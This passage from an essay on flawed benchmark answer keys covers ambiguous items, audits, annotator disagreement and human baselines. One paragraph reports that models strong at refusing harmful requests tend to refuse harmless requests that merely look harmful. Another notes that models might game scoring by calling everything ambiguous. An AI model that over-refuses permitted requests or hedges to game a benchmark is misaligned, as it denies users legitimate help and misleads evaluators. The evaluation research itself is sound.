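An audit could therefore flag a good key. Most people, like Llama 3.3, took Mary's offer to pay for mowing to mean that Paul went unpaid if nobody mowed. Newer models such as GPT-5 tended to apply textbook logic instead. If these models also did better on the rest of the test, the item would look wrongly keyed, even though the key matches what Mary conveyed.

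An item with a correct key can correlate negatively with the rest of a test because it measures something else. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Both answer keys can be right, since a model that refuses nearly everything will refuse the harmful requests and the harmless ones. An auditor who combined the benchmarks into one test might discard many of the harmless requests as faulty.

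Even within one benchmark, a single ability score can leave out a lot. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analyzed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions. Some models did better when the right answer was "Yes", others when it was "No", and some when it was option A rather than C. When the researchers removed the estimated effect of these tendencies, two models whose totals differed by only 14 right answers moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions. An auditor should look for such patterns before concluding that a key is wrong.

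Audits are still useful, because the errors they find are often as plain as the price of the shirt, and anyone can confirm them by doing the arithmetic. But with Rosa's problem, if stronger models choose (a), the audit will pass a key of (a) and fail a key of (b). The auditor learns how strong models read the question but not which reading a user would have had in mind.

Corrections to an answer key can also be one-sided. Auditors who recheck only the items that strong models miss will tend to raise those models' scores. Stanovich and West's opponents were selective in a similar way, questioning norms only when people violated them. A fairer review would include some items that nobody had flagged and would hide the models' answers from the reviewers.

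### Repairing an ambiguous question

The best time to deal with an ambiguity is before any model has answered. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), the first author marked 14 of 69 test cases as arguable before running any model and didn't change the keys afterwards. This keeps the results from influencing the keys, but it relies on one person to notice every ambiguity.

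One remedy is to write the intended reading into the question. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) gives a rule for when this is needed. If the answer depends on an assumption the reader can't infer unambiguously from the problem, the benchmark is at fault, not the model. The cab problem plausibly fails this test because it doesn't specify whether Blue and Green cabs are equally prone to such accidents. Adding a sentence that specifies this would fix the problem. In Rosa's problem, (a) could read "Rosa works in a bank, whether or not she gives to a charity".

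In the Linda experiments, those extra words reduced errors, but many people still misunderstood them. A benchmark that spells everything out also can't measure how well a model infers what a user means. Rewording therefore suits a test of probability but not a test of conversation.

A benchmark can measure both by asking each question with and without the conversational cue, which in Rosa's problem is her description. A model that chooses (a) only when the description is missing can apply the conjunction rule, but something in the description changes its answer. A model that chooses (b) both times either lacks the rule or takes (a) to exclude giving to charity. Adding "whether or not she gives to charity" to (a) would help to tell which.

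The two versions of a question must be alike except for the cue. If only one version comes in the middle of a conversation, the comparison mixes the effect of the cue with the effect of having a conversation. Weerasekara and colleagues found that even a neutral earlier message usually raised bias scores. The increase was largest for the planning fallacy and for favoring one's own group, and close to zero for anchoring, the pull of a number one has just seen. They also reversed the order of the options in half the cases, so that a preference for the first option wouldn't look like a bias.

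A benchmark could also give credit for pointing out the ambiguity. At present a model that does so usually gains nothing. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks score at least some answers by exact match, which gives no credit for "it depends on what you mean by (a)". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that questions such as whether a comment is toxic or a reply is helpful often have several correct ratings, depending on how the rater reads the instructions. That is a reason to give such credit, but evidence that it improves a benchmark is still lacking. Models might also learn to call everything ambiguous. A benchmark could guard against this by including clear questions on which hedging loses points, and by requiring a model to answer the question under each reading it names.

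Where informed people disagree, the key could accept more than one answer. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes a growing body of work on disagreement among annotators, the people who label data for training and testing models. In a study of whether one sentence follows from another, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, so it wasn't only noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) supports this by comparing two definitions of an error. Annotators departed from the shared label more often on ambiguous items, but their odds of giving a label they personally considered wrong were about a third lower on those items. This is what one would expect if they had read the items differently.

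Some researchers go further and compare the full distribution of a model's answers with that of people's. One measure, the Manhattan distance, adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions. On items like the one about pizza in the oven, 57% of people's answers were "yes". A model that always says "yes" is 0.43 too high on that answer and a total of 0.43 too low on the others, so its distance is 0.86. A model that says "yes" 57% of the time and gives the other answers as often as people do has a distance of 0, which is a perfect score.

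Matching the spread of people's answers makes sense if the model is standing in for a population. It makes little sense for an assistant, which would have to give different users different answers to the same question. It is better to accept either answer from an assistant. However, only disagreement among informed people should count. Most people choose the conjunction in the Linda problem, but many of them would withdraw that answer once they saw why it was wrong, so their choice is no reason to accept it under the literal reading.

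Annotators disagree too often for a benchmark to discard every disputed item. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. A model that graded the same turns with a yes or no scored 0.93 where all five agreed and about 0.76 where no answer had a majority. A benchmark limited to unanimous items would make that model look much more reliable than it is in ordinary conversation.

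Finally, people should answer the same questions as the models, under the same instructions. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with people. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison, but they took the human scores from earlier publications. They report scores on abstract selection tasks of 0.19 for people, 0.33 for GPT-4o and 1.00 for OpenAI's o1. The models answered only three such questions, so GPT-4o got one right, and the people may not have seen any of them.

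Comparing models with human scores from earlier studies is risky because people's answers depend so much on the wording. Among Hertwig and Gigerenzer's students, 13% broke the conjunction rule when the question was about frequencies and 67% when it was about probability. A model that broke the rule 40% of the time would look worse than people if compared with the 13% figure, but better if compared with the 67% figure. Morosi and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people the same sentences as the models. Doing so also exposed the weakness of their answer key for the pizza items.
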